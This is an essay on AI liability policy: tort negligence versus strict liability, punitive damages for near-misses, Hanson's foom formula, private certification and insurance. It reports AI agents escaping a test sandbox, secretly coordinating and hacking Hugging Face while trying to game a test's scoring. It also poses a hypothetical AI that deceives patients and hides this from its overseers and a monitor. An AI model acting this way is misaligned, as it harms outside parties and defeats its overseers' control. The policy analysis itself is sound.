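Suppose a model would earn its developer $20 billion, give everyone else $100 billion of benefits and cause $50 billion of expected harm. Releasing it would produce a net benefit of $70 billion, but a developer that had to pay for the expected harm wouldn't release it, because it would lose $30 billion. Such cases would be less likely if, as Weil believes, developers and their customers capture most of the benefits, but he gives no measurement that would settle whether they do.

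This is a good objection to charging developers for every risk while ignoring what others gain, but it is weaker against a particular precaution. If a $10 billion test averts $25 billion of expected harm and leaves the benefits intact, it is worth doing however large those benefits are. If the test also delays the model, at a cost to the public of $20 billion, the total cost is $30 billion and the test is no longer worth doing. External benefits are therefore a stronger argument against pauses and slow approvals than against work a company can do while it is still developing a model.

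Rules may also be better than lawsuits, an awkward result for people who prefer courts to regulators. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes when they judge whether a company should have taken a precaution. They find that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the harm expected from too few precautions.

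### When government failure costs more

Showing that a market fails does not show that a government would do better. Broughel points to golden rice, which scientists engineered to supply beta-carotene to people who lack vitamin A. By some estimates, regulation delayed it by as much as ten years, and he believes countless people died as a result. He also argues that regulations often cause what people call market failures, as when licensing keeps new competitors out.

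The reply has to compare costs. In Ball's case, a rule requiring the $10 billion precaution could waste up to another $15 billion on paperwork, delay and mistakes before it did more harm than good. Public choice economists would say this understates the rule's cost, because an agency created to require one sensible precaution will go on to require others. Broughel suggests any licensing law should at least expire unless strong evidence shows it is working, and an advocate could accept the same condition for a milder rule.

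Company law normally limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. A lender can agree to that limit in a contract, but a hospital hit by a cyberattack never agreed to it. Leaving the law as it is therefore keeps a government-made limit on what the owners of a dangerous company can lose. This is worth raising with someone who regards the present arrangement as a free market, although ending limited liability would do little if the shareholders couldn't pay $5 trillion either.

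### Acting on speculative probabilities

Broughel thinks most proposals fail before anyone considers their costs, because their proponents haven't shown that a problem exists. He wants regulators to show that there is a severe or systemic problem, define the result they want, and list and rank the alternatives. He doesn't accept a plausible theory as proof of a problem. The judgment-proof argument is a theory of why companies would take too little care, so meeting his standard also requires separate evidence that models can cause losses on this scale.

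Broughel assesses extreme risks by adapting questions that Fred Smith, the Institute's founder, asked in 1997 about the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. He asks whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks, is possible, how bad the risk is, and whether policy can reduce it at an acceptable cost. He then compares prevention, which relies on regulation, with resilience, which relies on markets making people rich enough to cope with whatever happens. Resilience is the better choice in four of his eight scenarios, and either might be in the other four. He concludes that resilience should be the default.

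That conclusion doesn't follow from counting scenarios. In the four where resilience wins, the technology is impossible, it is harmless, or no policy could achieve its aim. Nobody would choose prevention in those cases. The disagreement is about the other four, which his table doesn't settle. The Kyoto comparison is also less reassuring than he intends. He notes that the United States roughly met its emissions target without joining the treaty, but also that scientists now tend to agree about the warming once in doubt.

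His other comparison is Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss seems to justify any expense. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would justify spending everything we have. Broughel is right to reject this reasoning, and he instead demands evidence that the problem is real and that the proposed solution would work.

Ball's case is different because its loss is finite, so the precaution can cost more than it is worth. Halving the risk for $10 billion is worthwhile only if the chance of the attack is above 0.4%. At 0.1%, the precaution is worth only $2.5 billion, and nobody should require it. But society's loss is 6.25 times the company's at any probability. At 0.1%, the company would gain only $400 million from halving the risk, so it would skip a $1 billion precaution even though it would be worth $2.5 billion to society. People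 can therefore disagree widely about the probability and still agree that the company has too little reason to be careful, as long as they accept that the loss could be much larger than the company's value.

In a 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay, two long-standing critics of environmental alarm attack the forecasts of extinction in particular. Their main example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. It considered extinction through deliberate warming plausible because AI might secretly produce very potent greenhouse gases. The critics ask why an AI that could commandeer factories to make those gases couldn't also make more warheads.

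The criticism is fair, but it barely weakens the economic argument, which requires only a loss greater than $800 billion, not the end of humanity. The essay calls an AI-enabled nuclear war unthinkable even if people survived it, and acknowledges that criminals and governments can do terrible damage with software that has no aims of its own. Broughel also concedes that legal restrictions on access to AI software are reasonable if the software would probably give people easy access to methods of producing dangerous pathogens.

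### Why the argument does not select a remedy

A company has too little incentive to prevent losses much larger than its assets. Several remedies would strengthen the incentive, but Shavell found a weakness in each. Compulsory insurance makes companies pay for expected losses, but may make them careless if insurers can't observe what they do. A minimum-assets rule keeps out companies that couldn't pay for the damage they might do, but also some that would willingly pay for the risk they create. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that might do millions of dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only $100,000. A rule requiring enough assets to cover a $5 trillion loss would exclude nearly every AI company.

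Courts could extend liability to a parent company or other parties with assets, but this helps only if those parties can control what the developer does. They could also award punitive damages after smaller accidents. The threat of prison could deter managers who have nothing more to lose financially, but imprisonment is costly. Direct safety regulation is limited by what the regulator knows. It also leaves companies too eager to take on risky projects, because a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the losses it might cause. Shavell thought these weaknesses were a reason to combine approaches.

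Two years earlier, Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) had set out four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. For AI, the first and last favour liability, because developers know their own systems better than officials do and courts have little to do until somebody sues. The other two favour regulation, because a developer could owe far more than it owns and the victims of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attackers used.

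## Tort liability as an alternative to rules set in advance

Many people who oppose new AI regulation would still let victims sue AI companies. Tort law, which judges have mostly made case by case, allows an injured person to claim compensation from whoever wrongfully injured her. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai also lists two unlikely allies as supporters of liability: Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden.

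Liability appeals to free-market listeners because developers need no official's permission and pay only if their models hurt someone. Courts settle each dispute separately, so no dedicated agency develops. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think this also makes tort law harder to capture, because a company would have to influence many courts in many states, though they add that industries have long lobbied legislatures to limit lawsuits.

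Liability also leaves safety choices to the company. A developer that wants to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks might filter the model's answers, check customers' identities or delay the release, whichever costs least. But the company is only fully free to choose under strict liability, because in a negligence case a court has to judge its precautions.

### What a victim has to prove

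Suppose again that a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers. To win a negligence claim against the developer, the hospital must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, that the breach caused the shutdown, and that the hospital suffered damage of a kind courts compensate.

In principle, the developer owes the hospital a duty of care even without a contract between them, because people and companies owe reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. The criminal's involvement makes the case harder, because courts tend to excuse a defendant who could not have foreseen that somebody else would misuse its product. AI companies have publicly warned about such misuse, which makes it hard for them to call it unforeseeable. But judges have a good deal of freedom in deciding what counts as foreseeable, and some have protected gun manufacturers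 even from claims over misuse the manufacturers could foresee. Whether the hospital gets a trial might therefore depend on which state it is in.

Some free-market writers object to holding AI providers liable for their users' misconduct. Reason's *Don't blame AI labs for what hackers do with their tools* (2026) states this view in its title. At Cato, Solowey's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (2024) objected to a bill that would have made providers liable for some of their users' financial offences while requiring less proof of the providers' own state of mind. He thought the bill conflicted with both economics and long-standing legal principles.

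To prove breach, the hospital has to say what a careful developer would have done. Courts usually look to statutes, industry customs and expert witnesses. AI developers have few settled customs, and many leading experts have professional or social ties to the companies. The developer also holds most of the evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that, perversely, a company afraid of lawsuits may avoid investigating a danger so that no record exists for a plaintiff to find.

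Causation may be even harder to prove. The hospital has to show that something the developer did led to the model's behaviour, and that this behaviour led to the attack. Even if the hospital can identify the model, the developer can reply that the attacker would have succeeded just as well with a competitor's model.

Tort damages are simplest to award for physical injury and property damage. American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could leave many businesses interrupted by a cyberattack unable to recover damages. Tort law also deals poorly with harms such as election interference that involve no physical injury or property damage.

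People are suing despite these obstacles. FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a tally of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, including one brought by a Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism. But a claim can take years to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle before then, which leaves no precedent for later courts.

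### Weil's proposal: strict liability and damages for near-misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who described AI risk as a market failure, wants liability to be the main tool of AI policy. He would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm their models cause, which means they would have to pay for it however careful they had been. American courts already apply this rule to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals.

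When courts decide whether an activity is dangerous enough for strict liability, they weigh how large the risk is, how much of it remains when people take reasonable care, how useful the activity is and how common it is. Frontier AI development seems to fit at least two of these criteria, because few companies do it and even careful developers can't reliably control how their models behave. But courts rarely add new activities to those covered by strict liability, and they usually don't apply it to a manufacturer once a dangerous object has left its possession, so it might not cover a model that a customer is running.

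*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Strict liability also encourages safety research, because a company that pays for every accident it causes gains from inventing better safety practices, whereas under negligence it has little reason to look beyond established ones.

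Strict liability can't make a company pay for losses beyond its means. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, an award above the victim's loss, when a company causes an accident it can pay for but that shows it had risked something far worse.

In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million, but the people in charge of the system could hardly have known that it would deceive them only over a drug trial. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so Weil would let each patient recover another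 $20 million.

That sum is too low for Weil's own purpose, unless the accident was certain to happen. If the drug-trial accident had only a 10% chance of happening, the developer could expect to pay just $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To make the two equal, the award *D* has to satisfy

*D = pL / q*

where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *q* is the chance of an accident that exposes the danger and leads to an award. With *q* at 10%, the patients in Weil's example should recover $20 billion between them.

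Now take a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $10 billion.

| Chance of the smaller accident | Award needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion |
| 1.25% | $800 billion |
| 0.5% | $2 trillion |

A developer worth $800 billion, Dean Ball's figure for Anthropic, could not pay the award in the last row. The punitive damages would then have the same problem Weil meant them to solve, which is that a company can't pay damages larger than its worth. His method works best for dangers that are likely to cause minor harm before they cause a catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this, and says that companies confident that no such warning would come might rationally take too much risk.

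He also admits that the cheapest way to avoid the smaller accident may do little to prevent the catastrophe. For example, a developer could stop its system from lying to patients without making it less likely to deceive its overseers about something else.

The law presents obstacles too. Courts ordinarily require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and a plaintiff could seldom prove either against an AI developer. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The size of the award is a bigger problem. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the victim's loss would satisfy the Constitution, and Weil's multiple in the drug-trial example is 200. Legislators can't override that limit, although judges might accept a larger award if it followed a formula in a statute.

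A jury also has to estimate *p*, the chance of catastrophe. If one jury puts it at 1% and another at 0.1%, their awards will differ by a factor of ten. Weil replies that a regulator has to make the same estimate, at least implicitly, and earlier. By the time a jury meets, a particular system has failed in a particular way, and both sides have hired experts to explain what the failure means. This is a good reply to people who prefer regulators, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks neither a regulator nor a jury can know the probability.

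Punitive damages for near-misses also lose part of liability's original appeal to libertarians. The patients suffered $10 million of harm, and the other $2 billion is a penalty for a catastrophe that never happened. Rothbard would have rejected that penalty, since he wanted proof of an actual invasion. A libertarian who accepts that imposing a serious risk can violate rights has less reason to object, and may like that nobody can collect the money until the company has injured somebody.

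Weil would also require companies to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a company starts paying when it deploys the model. He opposes a cap on liability like the one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limited what nuclear operators could owe and left the public to bear the rest.

Weil accepts some direct regulation for cases that liability can't handle. Foreign courts might not enforce American judgments, and a developer may be unable to keep out another government's hackers, however large its liability would be. No one could sue over indirect effects either. If Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI then rushes out something dangerous to stay ahead, no court would make Meta pay for the harm.

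### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson, who is far less worried about AI than Weil is, proposed something similar in 2023. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that nobody can control it. Hanson doubted that this would happen, but he suggested strict liability with extra damages for any accident that resembled it:

*D = (M + H) × Fᴺ*

*H* is the harm to the victims, *M* is a minimum sum and *F* is a multiplier greater than one. *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the accident. The signs are that the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, had a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had owners who monitored it negligently, changed its values greatly, fought its owners for control of itself, or stole other people's property.

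Suppose *M* is $1 million and *F* is 4. A $9 million accident with none of the signs costs the company $10 million. With two signs it costs $160 million, and with four it costs $2.56 billion.

Hanson's jury counts features of an accident that has already happened instead of estimating the probability of a catastrophe. This is much closer to what juries normally do, and a developer can work out beforehand which features would increase the damages. But nothing ties the award to the actual risk. Legislators have to choose *M* and *F*, and each additional feature multiplies the award by the same factor, whether or not it makes a catastrophe four times likelier. Still, people who disagree completely about *p* might be able to compromise on a multiplier, so sceptics may find Hanson's version easier to accept.

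### Negligence, or regulation with lawsuits behind it

Weil's academic critics criticise his plan from two sides. Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over the development and release of general-purpose models. He notes that legal scholars have mostly been hostile to using negligence this way, but argues that its generality and flexibility are advantages here. Courts can apply the duty of reasonable care to dangers no legislator has thought of, which matters when models change every few months.

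Negligence also has a political advantage. A free-market listener already accepts that a careless driver should pay for the harm he causes and a careful one should not, and doesn't have to agree that AI resembles a tiger. But under negligence, courts have to judge the engineering, which Weil thinks they do badly. A court that follows industry custom also gives companies little credit for research that might show the custom is inadequate.

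The other criticism is that this approach relies too heavily on lawsuits. Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one, but they would use tort law to fill gaps until regulation exists and to reinforce it afterwards. Regulation can also strengthen lawsuits. If a statute requires a safety test and a developer skips it, a court will treat that as strong evidence of negligence.

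They also worry about companies that misjudge their own risk. Suppose five developers face the same liability, and one wrongly believes its model is perfectly safe. That developer expects to pay nothing and releases first, so the threat of lawsuits restrains every company except the one that most needs restraint. A rule that binds all five applies regardless of what each believes. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, since the insurer has its own money at stake and may not share the developer's optimism.

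His general reply is that regulation works when the regulator knows what safety requires. People know how to run a nuclear plant safely, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe, so there is no adequate list of precautions to enact. That seems right for very advanced systems but is less persuasive for ordinary security, where a regulator could require measures that competent engineers already know how to take, such as properly isolating a test environment.

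### The free-market case against liability

Some of liability's strongest critics come from the audience it is meant to attract. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argues that court-awarded damages are government action and therefore ultimately regulation. It cites the case of two people who needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe. A federal appeals court rejected their claim against the publisher because the threat of such lawsuits would deter people from sharing ideas. FIRE expects that developers facing broad liability for a chatbot's advice would stop their models from answering useful questions about health or household repairs. An AI agent breaking into a server is not much like a company publishing a book, and FIRE accepts that agents acting in the world may be a different matter.

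American lawsuits are expensive even for companies that win, because each side normally pays its own lawyers. Weil (2025) reports in *The case for AI liability* that Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, fears that different liability rules in different states would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Start-ups probably can't afford lawyers who know the law of every state, as large companies can. Lyons (2025) makes a similar point about start-ups and non-profits in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, but he objects more narrowly to special penalties for AI and would rely on the general principles that govern harmful conduct everywhere else. His approach would rule out most of Weil's plan but still allow ordinary negligence claims.

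Dean Ball argues from history in the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), observing that innovative technologies such as COVID vaccines, rocket launches, mobile-phone towers and internet services have often had limited exposure to lawsuits. The pattern is real, but it doesn't show that the protection caused the innovation, since legislators may protect technologies they already expect to be valuable. The precedent is also awkward for libertarians, because protection from lawsuits is a favour from the state that makes injured people bear the costs of harm somebody else caused.

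Ball prefers to settle responsibility by contract wherever possible. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to schedule operations. The developer could accept responsibility for mistakes and charge $1.2 million, or refuse it and charge $1 million. If the hospital can prevent most mistakes for $50,000 by having a nurse check the schedule, it will take the cheaper deal. A court applying one rule to every customer can't adjust for such differences between customers.

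However, contracts may favour the stronger party. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's note to businesses, describes a leading AI provider whose new terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A libertarian can answer that nobody has to sign, which is reasonable if several providers compete on terms but less convincing if they all insist on the same clause.

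### People who signed no contract

A contract between a developer and its customer can't bind people who never agreed to it, such as patients in a hospital that was attacked with a model's help. Ball himself raises this problem in Hyperdimensional, where he asks what should happen if an AI system makes a mistake its user could not have foreseen and somebody "who had no part in the matter" loses money as a result.

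Real cases can be trivial. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The person who lost her place had no agreement with the user's AI provider, and the user hadn't asked the agent to hack anything.

Bills in Rhode Island and New York deal with roughly this situation. Their premise is that if an AI system does something for which a human would be liable, somebody should be liable. The developer pays if neither the user nor anyone who modified the system intended the act or was careless about it. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* objects that under Rhode Island's version a developer could owe damages even if it took considerable care. That bill would also have courts presume that the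 AI system had whatever state of mind the claim requires, unless the developer proves otherwise, which makes it much easier for plaintiffs to win.

Those are serious changes, but the Rhode Island bill covers only injuries to people who were not using the system, which makes it much easier to reconcile with Ball's view. Customers and developers can still divide their own risks by contract, while tort law protects people outside the contract. A libertarian who calls a break-in a trespass already believes the owner has a claim against someone, so the disagreement is about who should pay when software breaks in.

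It also separates two cases that the slogan about hackers and their tools conflates. When a criminal misuses a model, a libertarian may reasonably want to pursue the criminal first. When the agent breaks in without instructions from anyone, there is no criminal, so the loss must fall on either the company that built or ran the agent or the person whose property it entered.

### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

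In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had weakened the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and put the models in an isolated environment with very limited network access. The models found a flaw that the software's makers didn't know about, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They got into some internal datasets and obtained credentials for other services. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't learn whose models were responsible until OpenAI came forward.

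Weil thought at first that the models were trying to get the solutions to their test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident the most severe activity of its kind it had identified from its models, and attributed it to models using "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

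This is close to a best case for a plaintiff. OpenAI has identified itself, described what it did and has the money to pay. The hardest part of causation is settled, but only because OpenAI admitted what it did. Proving foreseeability looks manageable too, because two years earlier van der Merwe and colleagues had described a hypothetical company whose researchers test a model's ability to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages other people's machines.

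The main dispute would be over breach. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil doubts that OpenAI was careless. The company had trained its models not to behave like this, had isolated them, and had a sensible reason for weakening the safeguards, since a test of hacking ability isn't much use if the model refuses to hack. He wrote that in July, and facts that came out later help the plaintiff. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an opinion article on Rep. Lieu's website, says the models roamed the internet unchecked for four days. A jury might forgive OpenAI for missing an unknown software flaw but still ask why nobody noticed 70,000 messages.

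If an OpenAI employee had broken in to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have been liable without proof that it was careless, because employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which is liable when its bouncer handles a customer too roughly, but not when the bouncer leaves the door to attack a romantic rival. The models' break-in was aimed at doing well on OpenAI's test, so it more closely resembles the bouncer's rough handling of a customer. But an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person, so this rule doesn't apply. The main federal hacking law doesn't fit either, because it requires intent.

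Strict liability would remove the argument about breach, and OpenAI would pay for the clean-up. That bill would hardly matter to a company of its size, but the punitive damages Weil proposes could be much larger. Suppose the break-in had a 10% chance of happening and the worst outcome was a $1 trillion attack on essential infrastructure. If a jury put the chance of that outcome at 1 in 100,000, the award would be $100 million. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $10 billion. Weil says the risk may have been small because the models pursued nothing beyond the test, but he adds that this narrow focus was the only barrier left. It's difficult to see how a jury would choose between $100 million and $10 billion.

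Hanson's formula would give a steadier answer. At least three of his signs seem to be present, since the models acted as agents, could do a wide range of tasks and took other people's data. With the same multiplier of 4, OpenAI would pay 64 times the damage plus the minimum sum. Lawyers would argue about whether OpenAI had monitored its agents negligently, because a finding of negligence would quadruple the bill.

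Other incidents might suit an ordinary negligence claim better. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations that people had misconfigured. Misconfiguring a test is much easier to call careless than missing a flaw nobody knew about. In May, attackers hit hundreds of packages on the RubyGems software registry. Independent researchers later linked the attack to OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. Until somebody proves the link, RubyGems has a causation problem that Hugging Face did not have.

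Congress is now debating the same choice between negligence and strict liability. Senator Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced an AI Agent Accountability Act in October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. OpenAI knew, because it was testing for hacking, so a case under the bill would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Representative Trahan's draft would hold the developer responsible even if they were reasonable. A libertarian could support the civil part of the Hawley–Murphy bill as a clearer statement of an old duty, but people who distrust prosecutors would find it harder to support prison for executives over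 what their software did.

Weil saw no sign in July that Hugging Face wanted to sue. In October, an editorial in DT Next's *Product liability* was still urging hacked companies to go to court, on the ground that judges can't work out how old law applies to AI until they have cases to decide. Victims may have good commercial reasons to settle quietly or drop the matter. If they do, developers will go on guessing what a break-in might cost them, and liability won't put a clear price on carelessness as it is supposed to.

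## Private certification and insurance in place of a regulator

A developer that can't predict how much a jury would make it pay might accept supervision in return for certainty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such a trade, in which private bodies would certify that a developer is careful. The law would then give that developer a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for meeting a stated standard.

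Free-market listeners tend to like private certification. A favourite example is Underwriters Laboratories, which was not created by statute. It began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894 with backing from insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned a building down. Dean Ball's proposal for private AI certifiers relies more on the state. The certifiers would need a government licence, and developers who opted in would get protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models, which only the state can grant.

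### How Ball's scheme would work

A legislature would set up a commission to license the certifiers. Its members would include officials with technical expertise, such as the director of the federal standards agency NIST, and outsiders chosen by Congress and the president. The commission could also investigate certifiers and close them down, but Ball would deny it broad power to write rules, to keep it from becoming an ordinary regulator.

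Each certifier would publish its own safety and security standards, and developers would decide whether to sign up. A certifier would audit each of its developers once a year, looking at the whole company because individual models change almost weekly. It might check how the company secures its training data, whether users can bypass its models' safeguards, and how it watches for criminal customers.

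In exchange, nobody could bring a tort claim against a certified developer over its customers' misuse of a model unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The hospital in the earlier example could still sue the criminal who shut down its computers. A certifier could withdraw this protection from a developer that broke its standards, and the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored such breaches.

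The protection covers only misuse by others, so it wouldn't have helped OpenAI after the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI was running the models itself. A year earlier, Ball had said he would keep liability in almost the same case, where a model escapes its test environment and starts defrauding strangers. It is less clear whether the protection would apply to the case of the Australian whose agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system, because he was a customer but hadn't misused anything.

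Ball wants several certifiers so that competition holds down costs and they can try different methods. One might specialise in start-ups, another in models released for anyone to run. The scheme would also compete with the courts, since a developer that prefers ordinary tort law could stay out. This competition answers part of Hayek's objection to regulators, because no official has to know in advance the best way to check a company.

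### The case for giving up some lawsuits

Ball compares frontier AI to the telephone network. If a swindler defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company, although a power company does pay when its badly maintained lines start a fire. Liability is usually limited to foreseeable harm, but he thinks this limit fails for AI because intelligence plays a part in nearly everything people do. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built partly on Anthropic's models. Someone harmed by Manus would have every reason to sue Anthropic, however little Anthropic had to do with the harm.

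Lawsuits are also a wasteful way to compensate people. Ball cites estimates that victims receive about half the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries.

The telephone comparison is less helpful to libertarians than it looks. Ball acknowledges that many of the industries with this protection from lawsuits are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the precedent is for replacing lawsuits with regulation. A phone company also can't tell which calls are fraudulent without listening in, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse at least some criminal requests.

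### Whether certifiers would compete by being lenient

Certifiers compete to give developers what they want, because developers are their customers. A developer wants legal protection as cheaply as possible, so a certifier could win business by asking few questions.

Credit-rating agencies show how private certification can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them and could take their business elsewhere. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Libertarians can fairly reply that regulations pushed banks and pension funds to hold highly rated securities, so issuers needed the rating whether or not anyone trusted it. But Ball's scheme would create demand in the same way, because the certificate would be valuable even if everybody knew the certifier was lax.

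Ball anticipates that companies might choose lenient certifiers. Under the proposal, if a certifier loses its licence, every company it certified loses its safe harbour, including companies that did nothing wrong. Suppose Company A and Company B both choose the most lenient certifier, which then loses its licence because B's model causes a disaster. A loses its safe harbour too, so both companies have a reason to avoid that certifier.

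How strong that reason is depends on the numbers. If the lenient certifier saves A $100 million a year and losing protection would cost A $2 billion, A should avoid that certifier only if doing so lowers the yearly chance of losing protection by more than five percentage points. The loss would be smaller than $2 billion if A could immediately move to another certifier. And if most of the industry had chosen the same certifier, the commission would be very reluctant to punish it, because doing so would expose all those companies to lawsuits. Ball calls the mechanism a blunt instrument. The mechanism would work better if each certifier also had to put up its own money, which it would forfeit to victims if it had been careless.

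One of the two financial bodies Ball has cited as precedents is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Nearly all brokers that deal with the public must belong to it, so they can't choose a more lenient body. This prevents private regulators from lowering their standards to attract members, but it also removes the competition Ball is counting on. FINRA is evidence that a private body can do a regulator's job, but it provides little evidence about how several would perform in competition.

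London's Alternative Investment Market, a stock market for smaller companies, is much closer to his plan. Every company on it must retain a "nominated adviser", a private firm that vouches for it when it joins, monitors it afterwards and reports breaches to the exchange. Advisers compete for clients. The system has lasted since 1995 despite scandals such as the collapse of the café chain Patisserie Valerie in 2019 after the discovery of false accounts. Advisers stay reasonably honest because investors can refuse to buy shares in a company whose adviser they distrust. That pressure is largely missing when an AI model harms outsiders, because a hospital that distrusts a model's certifier can't stop attackers from using the model against it.

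### What the safe harbour does to deterrence

Under a full safe harbour, a developer no longer pays damages when its carelessness lets customers misuse its models, so preventing that carelessness depends entirely on the certifier's standard.

An opt-in standard can't be very demanding, either. In the earlier example of a $5 trillion cyberattack, the developer expected to lose at most $8 billion through lawsuits. If a certifier required the $10 billion precaution, the developer would do better to decline the certificate and risk being sued. A voluntary scheme therefore has the same weakness as the liability it replaces. Certification may have other benefits, such as reassuring corporate customers, but they would have to be worth billions to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer in this example.

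Ball offers softer versions of this protection. It might apply only to harm below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage. Or the certificate might create a rebuttable presumption, meaning that a court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. The limit would at least keep developers liable for catastrophes, but certified developers would owe nothing for smaller accidents, which is the opposite of Weil's plan to make companies pay more than the damage those accidents do.

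A rights-based libertarian may care most that the deal between the developer and the certifier would cancel the claim of the hospital, which never agreed to it. Ball can answer that nobody has a right to sue the phone company over a stranger's fraud, so the deal takes nothing away. That answer is convincing if the developer did nothing wrong. But if the developer was careless, though not grossly so, the safe harbour makes the victim bear a loss that the developer would otherwise have to pay.

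### Leicht's objections

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht shares Ball's preference for a market-driven system but raises three problems.

A developer that believed it was about to release something world-changing might not care about lawsuits, because it would expect that no one could sue afterward. It would then have no reason to seek certification. Leicht concedes that such cases are unusual, but he suspects that they account for many of the ways AI could go badly wrong. Government would therefore need to be able to step in before a release, and it would have to build much the same expertise as the private certifiers. He worries that politicians would let the government's expertise decline once the certifiers were handling the day-to-day work.

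He also expects national security concerns to interfere. The government might exempt models it considers strategic, arguing that private auditors shouldn't see their secrets, and favoured developers would then escape the standards that bind everyone else. Or it might make certifiers meet expensive security requirements, which would keep new certifiers out and, in effect, let officials choose which ones exist.

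Leicht's remaining objection should trouble libertarians most. Ball's scheme works only if developers fear tort liability enough to join. Legislators who wanted it to succeed would therefore have a reason to leave a bad liability system unreformed, which would hurt every new technology without its own safe harbour. Leicht calls the threat of liability "quasi-coercive". He is right that developers aren't very free if they must choose between a certifier and unpredictable liability, though they would have more freedom than under a mandatory licence.

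### Compulsory insurance

A law could leave tort liability in place and require each developer to buy enough insurance to pay the people it injures. The insurer would then do the certifier's job with its own money at risk.

Suppose one model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion claim, and another has a 1-in-100 chance. Before overheads and profit, their annual premiums should be $1 million and $10 million. If a $3 million monitoring system halves the second model's risk, its premium drops by $5 million, so the developer has a reason to install the system even if no official has ordered it or knows it exists.

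All of this assumes that the insurer can tell the two models apart. Motor insurers price their policies from millions of past accidents, but nobody has a record of AI catastrophes, and a model released this spring may behave quite differently from last year's. Car crashes also mostly happen separately, whereas a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses for thousands of businesses on the same day.

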